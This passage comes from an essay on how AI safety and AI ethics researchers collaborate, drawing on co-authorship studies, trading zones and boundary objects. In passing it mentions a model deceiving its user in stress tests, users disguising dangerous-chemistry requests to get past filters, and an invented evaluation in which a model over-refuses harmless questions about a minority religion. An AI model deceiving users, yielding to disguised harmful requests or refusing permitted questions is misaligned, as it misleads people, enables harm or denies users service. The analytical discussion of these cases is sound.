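American researchers lead on both measures, but the Chinese share increases by the largest proportion when only highly cited work is counted. One reason may be that ETO counted only articles with an English title or abstract, which excludes work published only in Chinese. Chinese researchers who publish in English are presumably more likely to be writing for an international audience. Some articles also lacked information about where their authors were based.

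ETO's shares measure output and attention, not whether Americans and Chinese wrote any of these papers together. None of the studies above measures such collaboration in safety research, so the polarisation of AI research in general does not establish that safety research is polarised too. Safety researchers might collaborate more than others because their interests overlap, or less because governments consider the subject sensitive.

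### Companies and universities

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a measure much like the one for countries to study collaboration between companies and universities in about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They divided the share of papers with both company and university authors by the share expected if teams kept their real sizes but drew their members at random. A result of 1 would mean as much mixing as chance predicts. Monthly values were mostly between 0.23 and 0.37.

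For many papers, the automated classification could not determine where the authors worked. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these papers by hand for each year and used the results to reassign the rest, which raised the typical range to between 0.33 and 0.47.

Much of this shortfall arises because people write with their immediate colleagues. If a quarter of authors worked for companies, random selection would put both kinds of author on 76 percent of five-person papers, which no real field would come close to. Splitting universities into two halves by the alphabet would also give a value below 1. The trend is more informative. After the correction, mixed papers made up 27 percent of the total in 2021 and 28 percent in 2025, even though the average team had grown from 4.4 to 5.5 people and larger teams are more likely to include both kinds of author. The boom that followed ChatGPT therefore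 did not bring companies and universities closer, at least in public papers.

The averages also hide large differences between companies. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, at leading AI conferences, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba wrote the most papers with universities, while Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Peking universities wrote the most with companies. Google and Meta also published many such papers, but neither appeared in a network limited to pairs of institutions with more than five joint papers, so they seem to have spread their work over many partners. Microsoft Research Asia also complicates the national figures because it is an American company's laboratory in China. A count based on location would treat its papers with Tsinghua as purely Chinese, even though they connect an American employer to Chinese academics.

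### A map of 200 safety papers

The map of AI safety co-authorship by social science doctoral students, cited in the previous section, is the closest look at companies and universities within safety research. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 percent of the authors belong to a single network, in which a chain of co-authors links any one of them to any other.

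This is a weak form of connection, because two people count as connected however long the chain between them is. With about nine authors per paper, a few people who appear on several papers can join large groups.

The students argue that researchers with several affiliations connect the network, and that most of them changed employers in mid-career. Part of their prominence as brokers comes from the method. All co-authors of a paper are linked directly to each other, so someone with only one paper in the collection cannot be on the shortest path between two other people. Authors with several papers can be brokers, and they have also had more opportunities to list a second employer. Comparing people with the same number of papers would show how much the second affiliation matters.

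Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions in the collection. But they ranked well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions linked to other well-linked institutions. The students conclude that the companies are more insular than their output suggests.

Another of their results seems to conflict with this. They found an assortativity of 0.087, on a scale where 1 means institutions link only to their own type and about 0 means type makes no difference. However, a paper written entirely inside one company creates no link between institutions, so the measure leaves out the most insular work. The result shows that safety organisations cross between sectors fairly freely when they collaborate with each other.

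Readers mainly objected to the hand-picked sample, which the students had built from landmark works, reading lists and online forums. One commenter pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes recruit mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list the university where they are studying, so universities could look more central than they are.

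The students agreed that this might distort the results and said they would check how many of their brokers were mentors or fellows. They defended hand-picking, saying that keywords work badly in a fragmented field, but planned to test their results on a larger, less selective collection. Another reader suggested adding citations, noting that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had about 5,000. The students said they had considered this but found citations harder to interpret than co-authorship, and had no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a field of posts and preprints. Until they publish the larger comparison, the finding that the companies often publish alone is more certain than the ranking of universities above companies.

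Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) support that finding with a larger sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They studied 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five American AI companies and six American universities. They mention "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities but give no figure, and add that people constantly move between the two.

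Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. For generative AI overall, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Outsiders evidently read what the companies publish, though some of the citations come from other companies. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) found in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another, but the preference was only about 2 percent in their conference data, which end in 2022.

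### What companies choose to study

Companies and universities also differ in what they study. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) examined 519 firms that had published at least one AI paper between 2010 and 2022, and found that only 34.5 percent had published anything on responsible AI, meaning the ethical and social implications of the technology. From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29 to 37 percent at leading AI conferences but stayed between 20 and 23 percent at three responsible AI conferences, including FAccT and AIES. Company papers on responsible AI focused on technical topics such as explainability and less often covered human rights or environmental harm.

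IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, publishing responsible AI research at rates comparable to elite universities. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three conferences had at least one author from a company. But company patents rarely cited this literature, so the study found little sign that the research influenced products. Patents are an incomplete record of such influence, since a company can change how it tests a model without patenting anything.

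Strauss and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their study, 16 percent of company papers on generative AI dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of university papers. But the two studies count different things. Strauss and colleagues included work on aligning and testing models, which dominates the output of the five companies they chose, and found that research on ethics and bias had become almost entirely academic. The other study used a classifier trained on papers from the three responsible AI conferences, where alignment research is less common, and covered hundreds of firms that do not build leading models.

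The divide between AI safety and AI ethics research appears to partly coincide with the divide between companies and universities. If so, an ethics researcher who wants to work with a company's alignment team would have to cross both divides.

### What no dataset measures yet

No dataset combines safety research published only in Chinese with research published in English. Adding the Chinese papers would raise China's share of the field but would probably add few international ties, since American researchers seldom write papers in Chinese. It could also show how often Chinese-language papers cite American safety research and how rarely American research cites them, which co-authorship data cannot show.

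Unpublished company research is a larger gap, and it may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The published record leaves out work that companies keep to themselves, so it makes them look more open than they are. It also makes universities look more central to the network, because they publish most of what they do. Counting papers cannot show whether a company has stopped doing safety research or only stopped releasing it.

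## Working languages between fields

Two research groups can work together without sharing a theory, but they need enough common language for the task. Philosophers of science have long asked how much is enough, and the best-known answer is discouraging.

In the 1960s the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that rival theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for comparing them in full. A point-by-point comparison would need a neutral language that could express the consequences of both theories without loss. The logical positivists, philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, had hoped to build such a language from plain reports of observation. Kuhn held that this was impossible because people's theories shape what they report. For example, chemists who believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston took certain experiments to show the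 absence of phlogiston, while later chemists took the same experiments to show the presence of oxygen.

Kuhn was writing mainly about theories that replace one another, but his argument also applies to groups that work side by side. Safety and ethics researchers, for instance, understand "alignment" differently. If what each side means by the word depends on everything else that side believes, the two could keep misunderstanding each other however often they met.

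### Exchange without full agreement

*Trading Zone*, by the historian of science Peter Galison, describes the same difficulty within a single discipline, physics. In the twentieth century, theorists, experimenters and instrument makers each had their own journals and conferences, and theorists and experimenters often disagreed about which entities exist and how to demonstrate their existence. By Kuhn's criteria, these groups were separate communities with incommensurable beliefs, yet they regularly worked together.

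Galison's reply to Kuhn is that groups can cooperate without full translation. He drew on anthropologists' studies of trade between peoples with little in common. Two groups can agree to swap objects while disagreeing about what the objects are for. One side may regard a statuette as sacred and the other as decoration. A trading zone is a setting in which groups coordinate on a local task in this way, without agreeing on the wider meaning of what they exchange.

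Trading partners often develop a simplified language, and Galison borrows linguists' names for its stages. A jargon is a handful of shared terms. A pidgin has rules for combining them but serves only limited purposes. A creole is rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. Galison's scientific example of a creole is biochemistry, which students can now train in from the start. Many of these languages never become creoles. Some Korean-English pidgins from the Korean War disappeared when the fighting stopped, and "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to create after 1945, more or less died out.

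### Physicists and radio engineers

Galison's most fully developed case in *Trading with the Enemy* is the building of microwave radar during the Second World War. American theoretical physicists understood electromagnetic fields but needed the radio engineers' experience to design the apparatus, and the engineers needed the physicists to produce effective circuits.

The engineers contributed a method of calculation. They treated each component as a box, worked out how its output depended on its input, and replaced it on paper with the simplest circuit that behaved the same way. For example, one 200-ohm resistor can replace two 100-ohm resistors connected end to end without changing anything measured from outside. The physicist Julian Schwinger's job was to find such "equivalent circuits" for microwave devices, whose behaviour is much harder to calculate.

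Both groups could calculate with equivalent circuits, which left out every internal physical detail that did not affect a device's output. An engineer could therefore use Schwinger's result without following the theory behind it.

After the war, Schwinger applied the same habit to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. He ignored the aspects of particle collisions that did not affect the final state. According to Galison, this became the basis of Schwinger's approach to renormalisation, a way of getting finite, precise predictions from the theory. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan, arrived at a similar reformulation, and both men later said that their radar work had been important to it. Richard Feynman reached an equivalent theory after spending the war on the atomic bomb, so radar work was not the only possible route.

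In a second case, the two fields began with much less in common. Mathematicians had struggled since the late nineteenth century to count curves of various types on a certain geometric surface. Around 1990, physicists working on string theory claimed they could get the answers in hours using methods the mathematicians found incomprehensible. For curves of the third degree, the physicists' answer was 317,206,375 and the mathematicians' was 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number.

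At first, the two groups shared only this number. It convinced each side that the other knew something worth learning, and joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. Safety and ethics researchers will seldom get such a clear reason to trust each other, because few questions about AI harm have an answer that two groups can calculate independently by unrelated methods and compare digit by digit.

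A simplified language can still be difficult. In the 1960s James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory. The volume for experimenters gave rules for drawing diagrams of particle interactions and turning them into probabilities, but left out most of the explanation of why the rules worked. Even so, some of its calculations were more elaborate than the proofs in the volume for theorists.

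### Objections, and the problem of power

Galison answers five objections to the idea of a trading zone. One is that trade requires separate, stable cultures, whereas every science is already a mixture. He replies that a group only has to change slowly enough to remain recognisable, as a university does when it grows out of a seminary. Another objection is that the word "trade" implies money and self-interest. Galison replies that people also exchange gifts and favours, and that young physicists circulate among laboratories without anyone making a profit.

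A third complaint is that "language" is only a metaphor and neglects the material side of science. Galison uses the word broadly, for any system with rules of combination, including diagrams, computer code and electrical circuits. He also accepts that the concept of a trading zone would be useless if it applied everywhere. It applies only where practices and values come in fairly stable bundles. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin was both a theorist and an experimenter, so describing a trading zone between theory and experiment in his work would make little sense.

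The objection that matters most for AI is that trade sounds like a voluntary agreement between equals, but a strong group may impose its terms. Galison points out that the physicists had more prestige than the radio engineers and controlled the radar programme, yet the engineers' methods changed the physicists' most abstract theory. Some linguists think that in unequal encounters the weaker group often supplies the grammar of the new language and the stronger group supplies the vocabulary. Galison suspects that the radar engineers similarly supplied strategies of calculation while the physicists supplied terms, but he does not offer this as a general law.

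This counters the claim that influence runs only from the strong to the weak, but it does not show that the weaker side can refuse a bad exchange. The engineers had protection regardless of their prestige because the physicists could not build radar without them. An outside AI researcher cannot study a company's model unless the company grants access, and the company may not need that particular researcher at all. Galison allows for an extreme case in which the weaker group contributes essentially nothing, as when a laboratory operates like a colonial outpost and rejects all local materials and people.

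### Four kinds of trading zone

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with Michael Gorman, a psychologist of science, made coercion part of their classification. They asked whether exchange is voluntary or coerced, and whether the groups end up with one culture or remain separate. The answers give four types:

| | One shared culture results | Cultures stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | *Inter-language*: the groups create a new common language, as in biochemistry | *Fractionated*: the groups coordinate through shared objects or through people who speak both languages |
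| Coerced | *Subversive*: one group's language and practices displace the other's | *Enforced*: one group makes the other cooperate, with little exchange of ideas |

A collaboration can change from one type to another or contain one type inside another. The mathematicians and string theorists began with separate cultures and moved towards a common language. The radar collaboration is harder to classify, because the war pushed both groups into an exchange that they also had their own reasons to want.

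The typology shows alternatives to a merged discipline, which people often treat as the natural goal. Fractionated exchange lets both groups keep their own standards, which suits communities that disagree about values. The typology also shows how a merger could go wrong. If ethics researchers could get funding and computing power only by adopting safety researchers' benchmarks, the two fields might come to share a vocabulary because ethics researchers had given up their own.

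Fractionated exchange often relies on interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialty's language without the ability to do its practical work. Collins and Evans, whose book was reviewed in American Scientist (2008), contrast it with contributory expertise, the skill to take full part in an activity such as running experiments. Their main example is Collins himself, who spent years studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. The proposed test, which resembles Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, is whether an outsider can pass for a physicist in conversation, as long as nobody asks for mathematics or work with equipment.

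Galison finds the argument persuasive but interprets the skill differently. He thinks specialists already use a simplified language among themselves, for instance over lunch, and that the outsider learns this language. On either account, an ethicist or official with this fluency could ask a company's engineers useful questions about how they trained a model, and notice an evasive answer. They would still need someone who can do the engineers' work to check the training run.

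### Measuring the cost of jargon

Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Cultural Holes*, tried to measure how well one field's language serves another. They used citations to sort papers in the JSTOR archive into fields, then counted how often each field used particular phrases in the full text. Their measure draws on information theory, where an efficient code gives short codewords to common messages and long ones to rare messages. A phrase that makes up a fraction *p* of a field's usage ideally gets a codeword of −log₂ *p* bits, so a phrase used half the time takes 1 bit and one used an eighth of the time takes 3.

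As Yang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information*, explain, the measure imagines a writer from one field and a reader from another, each with a codebook suited to their own field. If the writer's field uses each phrase with frequency *p* and the reader's field uses it with frequency *q*, then:

efficiency = entropy ÷ cross-entropy = (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*) ÷ (−Σ *p* log₂ *q*)

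The entropy is the average number of bits per phrase in the writer's own code. The cross-entropy is the average when the same text has to go through the reader's code. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two fields use only four phrases:

| Phrase | Writer's frequency | Bits in writer's code | Reader's frequency | Bits in reader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward model | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
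| jailbreak | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| transparency | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| discrimination | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

- Entropy: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits
- Cross-entropy: ½ × 3 + ¼ × 3 + ⅛ × 2 + ⅛ × 1 = 2.625 bits
- Efficiency: 1.75 ÷ 2.625 = two thirds

The text takes 50 percent more bits in the reader's code than in the writer's. Two fields with identical phrase frequencies would have an efficiency of 1. Yang and colleagues call this efficiency a "distance", which is confusing because a higher value means easier communication.

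The result can depend on who is writing. A reader whose field used all four phrases equally often would need 2 bits for each, giving an efficiency of 1.75 ÷ 2, or 0.875. If that reader replied, the efficiency would be 2 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.889. The formula also fails when a writer uses a phrase that never occurs in the reader's field, because the cross-entropy becomes infinite, so any practical version has to assign such phrases some small frequency.

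Vilhena and colleagues found that communication becomes less efficient as fields get further apart in the citation network, but at different rates. Jargon split the ecological sciences into fragments, while the social sciences were relatively integrated, a difference that citations alone would not have revealed. Reagans, Burt and Liu note in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* that jargon can also strengthen cohesion within a group, even as it hinders communication with others. A field that gave up its specialised vocabulary to please outsiders might therefore lose some of its cohesion.

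Fields differ in their visuals as well as their words. Yang and colleagues compared more than five million figures from preprints and found that computational linguistics papers looked different from other computer science papers, with far more tables, even though the two groups were close in the citation network.

### One word with several meanings

The efficiency measure counts phrases without accounting for their meaning. If safety and ethics researchers used "alignment" equally often, the word would look perfectly shared, even if one group meant control and the other meant serving the right people's values. The measure can therefore miss the misunderstandings that are hardest to notice, because readers have no reason to look up a familiar word.

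*Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) used 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields to study how the meanings of words differ between fields. For 4,407 common words, a language model predicted which other words could replace each occurrence. An algorithm then grouped the replacements that tended to appear together, and each group counted as one sense of the word. "Kernel", for example, had one sense typical of agronomy, where "grain" was a likely replacement, and another typical of operating systems research.

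"Bias" had distinct senses in several fields. Its most likely replacement was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics, "preference" in cognitive psychology and "error" in climatology. Across subfields, having distinctive words did not correlate significantly with using common words in distinctive senses. Biology stood out for its unusual words, whereas mathematics, technology, physics and economics often gave ordinary words special meanings, which can mislead outsiders even when the text looks easy to read.

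Even this method would probably miss some disagreements between AI safety and AI ethics. It distinguishes a word's senses by the words that can replace it, and this works well for "kernel", which can refer to grain or to operating systems. But a computer scientist and a lawyer might both accept "just" or "equitable" as a replacement for "fair" and still use quite different tests of whether a system is fair.

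### Is AI safety a trading zone?

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, describes AI safety as "a space between fields" and a trading zone linking universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments. It combines a study of safety experiments, a map of collaboration networks and an analysis of job advertisements.

The experiments fit Galison's idea best. According to the paper, they make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible through methods such as stress tests and existence proofs. Suppose an experiment shows that a model will deceive its user under certain conditions. A researcher who fears an AI takeover may see an early warning, while a sceptical engineer sees an ordinary defect. They can still agree on what the model did and work together to stop the deception.

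The collaboration map is weaker evidence of a trading zone, which requires groups with different practices and beliefs. Like the 200-paper network study, the map shows researchers with "hybrid credentials" linking academic and commercial institutions. But a machine-learning researcher who moves from a university to a company may keep the same methods, vocabulary and friends, so the people who link these institutions could all belong to a single research culture despite having different employers.

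Exchange between safety researchers and government officials is a more likely example of a trading zone, because the two groups are trained differently and answer to different people. The same may be true of safety researchers and the engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Good evidence of a trading zone would be terms or procedures that both groups use for a joint task but understand differently outside it.

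In *Making problems*, Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about AI ethics, saying that encounters between disciplines there have not yet developed into established trading zones. Drawing on the typology, they suggest that AI ethics may instead have "ambassadors" who carry messages between disciplines that otherwise keep to their own practices. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because the sociologists use "trading zone" for exchanges of collaboration and resources between institutions, while Moats and colleagues are looking for a hybrid language.

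### How a mixed team finds a joint problem

Moats and colleagues argue that disagreements over terms can help a team work out what its problem is. Many policy reports assume instead that disciplines must settle their terms before they can cooperate. Moats and colleagues quote Tim Gardam of the Nuffield Foundation, a British research funder, who called some clarity of definition a "precondition" for building better evidence. American and Chinese nuclear experts acted on a similar view when they compiled a joint glossary.

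Their evidence is their own attempt, begun in 2020, to map the field of AI ethics. The team included sociologists of science, an anthropologist, a philosopher and specialists in scientometrics, the quantitative study of scientific publications. Moats first wanted to detect unequal collaborations between disciplines. Colleagues objected that a computer scientist might do AI ethics without working with a philosopher. The team then changed its question from how to detect interdisciplinary work to what forms it takes.

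Next, the group had to decide which papers belonged to the field. A search for "artificial intelligence" together with words beginning "ethic" found only 1,287 papers from 2000 to 2019. Some members wanted to rely on how researchers described their own work, and others on clusters of citations. The group settled on scoring a list of terms by how central each seemed to the field, and kept the 5,455 papers that scored at least 5 for AI and 5 for ethics. On the ethics list, "ethics" scored 5 points, "fair" 4, "risk" 3 and "safety" only 1. If each term counted once, a paper whose only ethics terms were "safety" and "risk" would have scored 4 and been left out.

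The team agreed on a list and a threshold because they needed a set of papers, and no one had to give up their own idea of what a research field is. This is very close to what Galison means by local coordination. Moats and colleagues found no established trading zone in AI ethics, but they seem to have made a small one themselves. The scores also show how a practical compromise can settle a larger question almost unnoticed, in this case how much safety research counts as AI ethics.

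A later disagreement concerned maps of these papers. Moats complained that the maps did not "work", and a colleague asked what that meant. Moats was looking for clusters that would reveal controversies, while the scientometricians wanted broad patterns. The team decided to use the maps to start discussions with AI ethics practitioners instead of treating the maps as the truth about the field. In two focus groups, participants criticised the maps for omitting work they considered important, such as research on sustainability. The team was disappointed at first, then realised that the complaints showed how search terms favour some disciplines over others.

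These examples show that disagreement can improve a question, but not how often it does. The team members trusted one another and worked part-time, without deadlines, on what they call a "passion project". They identified the turning points afterwards, partly to test a philosopher's theory that tension between disciplines produces new problems, so they were likely to notice tensions that had helped. Teams that gave up after disagreeing over definitions would not have written such a paper.

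Focus group participants disagreed about when to define terms. One recalled a social scientist who wanted to leave terms open so that everyone could feel included, and said the discussion ended there. Another participant, a social scientist, replied that finding out where terms are unclear is part of the work. Galison's approach suggests defining only what a task requires. A team testing a lending system could agree to compare approval rates between groups without agreeing on what fairness is.

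Such an agreement risks leaving out something important. Engineers could ignore the inside of a radar component because they could measure its output and confirm that nothing relevant had changed. A team that reduces fairness to approval rates has no comparable check. It may leave out how applicants came to have unequal incomes, which some members may consider the main issue.

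## Objects that both sides can use without agreeing on their meaning

Groups that keep their own languages can still coordinate through what sociologists of science call a boundary object. This is a thing, document or concept, such as a map, a form or a collection of samples, that several groups use in different ways but that keeps enough common structure for them to work together. Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* from the early history of a zoology museum.

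### A museum in Berkeley

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California in 1908. She chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. Grinnell wanted to show how changes in the environment drive natural selection. To do that, he needed records of which animals lived together in a place at a given time of day and season, and comparable records from the same place decades later.

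Few of the people he depended on cared about the theory. Alexander wanted to document California's wildlife before farms and towns replaced it. She paid for the building, the staff and the expeditions, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. Amateur naturalists wanted enjoyable trips, support for conservation and a part in serious science. Trappers wanted money. Alexander complained that they could hardly kill an animal "without whacking him on the head", which broke the skull. The university's administrators wanted prestige and donations.

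Grinnell coordinated these people with strict but simple instructions. Collectors had to number all specimens from an expedition in a single series, give the county and altitude of each capture, and describe the habitat in a notebook with a standard format. Star and Griesemer stress that the instructions covered how to collect but not why. Collectors didn't need to know any biological theory, and people who might have disagreed about evolution had no reason to discuss it.

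The museum's scientists then used the records to develop theory in stages. They listed the species found at each location and mapped where each species' range ended. They also mapped conditions such as temperature and rainfall, then overlaid the two sets of maps. If the edge of a species' range closely followed a change in some condition, that condition was probably why the species lived no further out. Collectors who rejected Darwin's theory could still supply usable records, as long as they noted details such as altitude accurately.

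Star and Griesemer describe boundary objects as flexible enough to suit each group's needs and "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". They are loosely defined when groups share them and become more exact when one group uses them for its own work. The museum had four kinds, a list that Star and Griesemer do not consider complete:

| Kind | What it is | Example | Difference it helps to manage |
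|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which people take what they need | The museum's specimens | Groups study different units, such as one animal or a whole population |
| Ideal type | A simplified description that matches no single case exactly | The concept of a species | One group works with concrete things, another with abstractions |
| Coincident boundaries | A shared outline with different contents | The map of California, which amateurs filled with trails and campsites and biologists with ecological zones | Groups have different goals |
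| Standardized form | A form that gathers the same information everywhere | The record of each capture | People work far apart in different conditions |

The museum succeeded, but Star and Griesemer did not compare it with one that failed. This makes it hard to tell how much of its success came from the shared objects and how much from Alexander's money, which gave her the power to hire and fire staff. They also acknowledge that they had much fuller records of Alexander and Grinnell than of the collectors and trappers, so any resentment of the rules among the collectors and trappers may be missing from the history.

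### When several meanings are not enough

Researchers in many fields adopted the term "boundary object", often for anything that people interpret in more than one way. Star objected to this in a 2010 essay, which appears in German translation in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (Star, 2017). People can interpret any object in several ways, so this property alone doesn't distinguish boundary objects from other objects. Users of the term had mostly ignored its other two components. One is a structure that grows out of what the groups need to know and do together. The other is movement back and forth between a vague shared version of the object and the more exact versions each group makes for itself.

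Star thought it unproductive to observe that the American flag means different things to different people. She was more interested in the people who make, advertise and distribute flags, and how they arrange their work. A single word could occasionally serve as an object that both sides can use, as when archaeologists and classicists worked together to interpret words on the Rosetta Stone. In general, she found the concept most useful for studying organisations.

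Star did not like to police other people's use of the term. Still, her essay supplies a workable test for candidates in AI:

1. Groups with different purposes use the object for joint work.
2. Some part of it stays the same for all of them.
3. Each group adapts it for its own work and later returns to the shared version.

The first condition is harder to check than it sounds. In the early 1990s, Star visited more than forty laboratories to study how biologists used a system for sharing data on a species of worm. Several groups said they used it, but then could not find it on their computers or explained that they were just about to start. A company's statement that it uses a certain benchmark or safety framework also needs to be checked in person.

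### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that stay the same for everyone, so people can use it to compare AI models. An engineer may read the score as a measure of progress, while an ethics researcher may read the choice of tasks as a claim about which harms matter. A hospital may buy a system partly because of its score.

Most benchmarks probably don't qualify as shared objects of this kind, even though different groups interpret them differently. If engineers use a benchmark to rank their models and everyone else only quotes the ranking, the groups are not working together, and the benchmark is a standard within one community. A benchmark would qualify if, for instance, ethics researchers wrote some of the tasks, engineers used the failures to retrain a model, and both groups then met to revise the tasks.

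A benchmark could help two communities coordinate even if it measured the wrong thing. Star describes how the nineteenth-century physiologist David Ferrier located functions on the brains of monkeys and copied the areas onto a drawing of a human brain. She compares this to using a map of the Paris metro to explain traffic in Cleveland. Doctors and laboratory scientists still found the drawing useful as a basis for discussion, and adapted it when they needed a real map. If two communities forgot to check their shared benchmark against actual use, they might share a false sense of safety.

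### Safety cases

Safety engineers have long written safety cases, or structured arguments backed by evidence, for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. Suppose an AI company claims that it can offer a model on its website without giving anyone significant help to make chemical weapons. It might support the claim with three narrower ones:

- The model gives such help only when users disguise their requests.
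- A filter blocks nearly all disguised requests.
- Staff quickly suspend the accounts of people who keep trying.

These claims and their evidence stay fixed while different people work on them. Engineers can treat the case as a list of tests to run, and managers can treat it as a reason to release the model. A regulator can look for the weakest step, for example by asking how the company knows that it has tried every kind of disguise. An ethics researcher might object to the scope, since the case leaves out people whose harmless requests the filter blocks. They work together to decide whether the company may release the model, and under what conditions.

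A safety case is therefore the strongest of these candidates, as long as the other groups can challenge it and the company has to respond. If the company writes it alone and files it away, the groups can't use it to coordinate.

A safety case can fail even when several organisations handle it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The contractor had treated the case as a paperwork exercise because people assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe. The defence ministry's team and its independent adviser did not examine the argument closely enough to catch the problem.

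### "AI safety" as a contested term

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) argues that AI safety is itself a boundary object because different communities share a loose understanding of it but no precise definition. For example, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination in ordinary use as a safety problem, whereas California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet the requirements of either document and fail those of the other.

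Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three definitions of the field:

- On the broadest, it includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.
- On the second, it deals mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause.
- On the third, it is a branch of safety engineering and uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

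They think many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, yet speak and act as if one of the narrower ones were true. The choice of definition influences which projects get priority and which experts governments consult.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want everyone to adopt the broad definition. It would bring research on bias and privacy into the field, but not all of AI ethics. They acknowledge that it leaves out much work on who may legitimately hold power, and work that seeks justice for people AI has already harmed. It also assumes that people know what counts as a harm and can measure it, which some ethics researchers dispute. If both sides agreed on this definition, they would therefore argue about what "harm" means instead.

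The phrase "AI safety" alone fails the strict test. Little about its meaning stays fixed except a general wish to avoid harm, and people can use it for years without working together. Wang's example of the 2023 US executive order on AI is a better candidate. The order covered subjects including civil rights, disruption to jobs and biological weapons, and it gave tasks to many government agencies. The agencies had one fixed text to interpret and act on, so the order may have worked as a boundary object until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The same could be true of a funding programme or an institute with "AI safety" in its name. In each case, people would coordinate through the document or organisation that the phrase labels.

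### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". *Shipin anquan* is food safety, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity and *guojia anquan* is national security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. Chinese speakers can add a few words to make the same distinction, but they don't have to.

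This makes joint statements easier to write. The English text can use "AI safety" and the Chinese text *rengong zhineng anquan*, and neither side has to specify whether its term covers espionage or political speech. Drafters can then focus on dangers that both governments recognise, such as losing control of an advanced system.

The same vagueness can hide different commitments. A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets *anquan* requirements for generative AI, and translators render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". The standard's list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert state power, and also covers discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. If an American company agreed to share methods for *anquan* testing, its staff might have bias and dangerous chemistry in mind, while their Chinese partners might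 also expect tests for forbidden political content.

The English term can hide just as much. Wang points out that American controls on chip exports to China become a safety measure in a story about an AI cold war, because they limit the spread of the most capable systems. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an American proposal on "AI safety" was meant to prevent accidents or to slow China down.

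In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Both names can be translated into the same Chinese phrase, so a reader of the translation could miss that the institute had moved away from bias, which matters a great deal to ethics researchers.

Like "AI safety", *anquan* has several meanings and on its own fails the test for a boundary object. An entry in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary comes closer. It keeps the two definitions side by side, each delegation can apply its own at home, and both can return to the entry when they draft a text. The entry is a boundary object only if people use it that way.

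### One evaluation with three users

Safety evaluations can test for very different harms at once. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention hate speech and instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Suppose that a company gives a model 2,000 requests of both kinds, along with harmless questions to check whether it refuses too much. All the figures here are invented:

| Type of request | Number | Errors |
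|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chemistry, asked openly | 500 | 0 answered |
| Dangerous chemistry, in disguise | 500 | 10 answered |
| Hateful text about a social group | 500 | 20 answered |
| Harmless questions about one minority religion | 100 | 30 refused |
| Harmless questions about other groups | 400 | 20 refused |

The model makes 80 errors, so its overall score is 96 percent. A safety researcher would probably start with the ten answers about dangerous chemistry, work out which disguises succeeded and recommend a stricter filter. An ethics researcher would compare the refusals and find that the model refuses to answer 30 percent of harmless questions about the minority religion but only 5 percent of those about other groups, so people who ask about that religion get much worse service.

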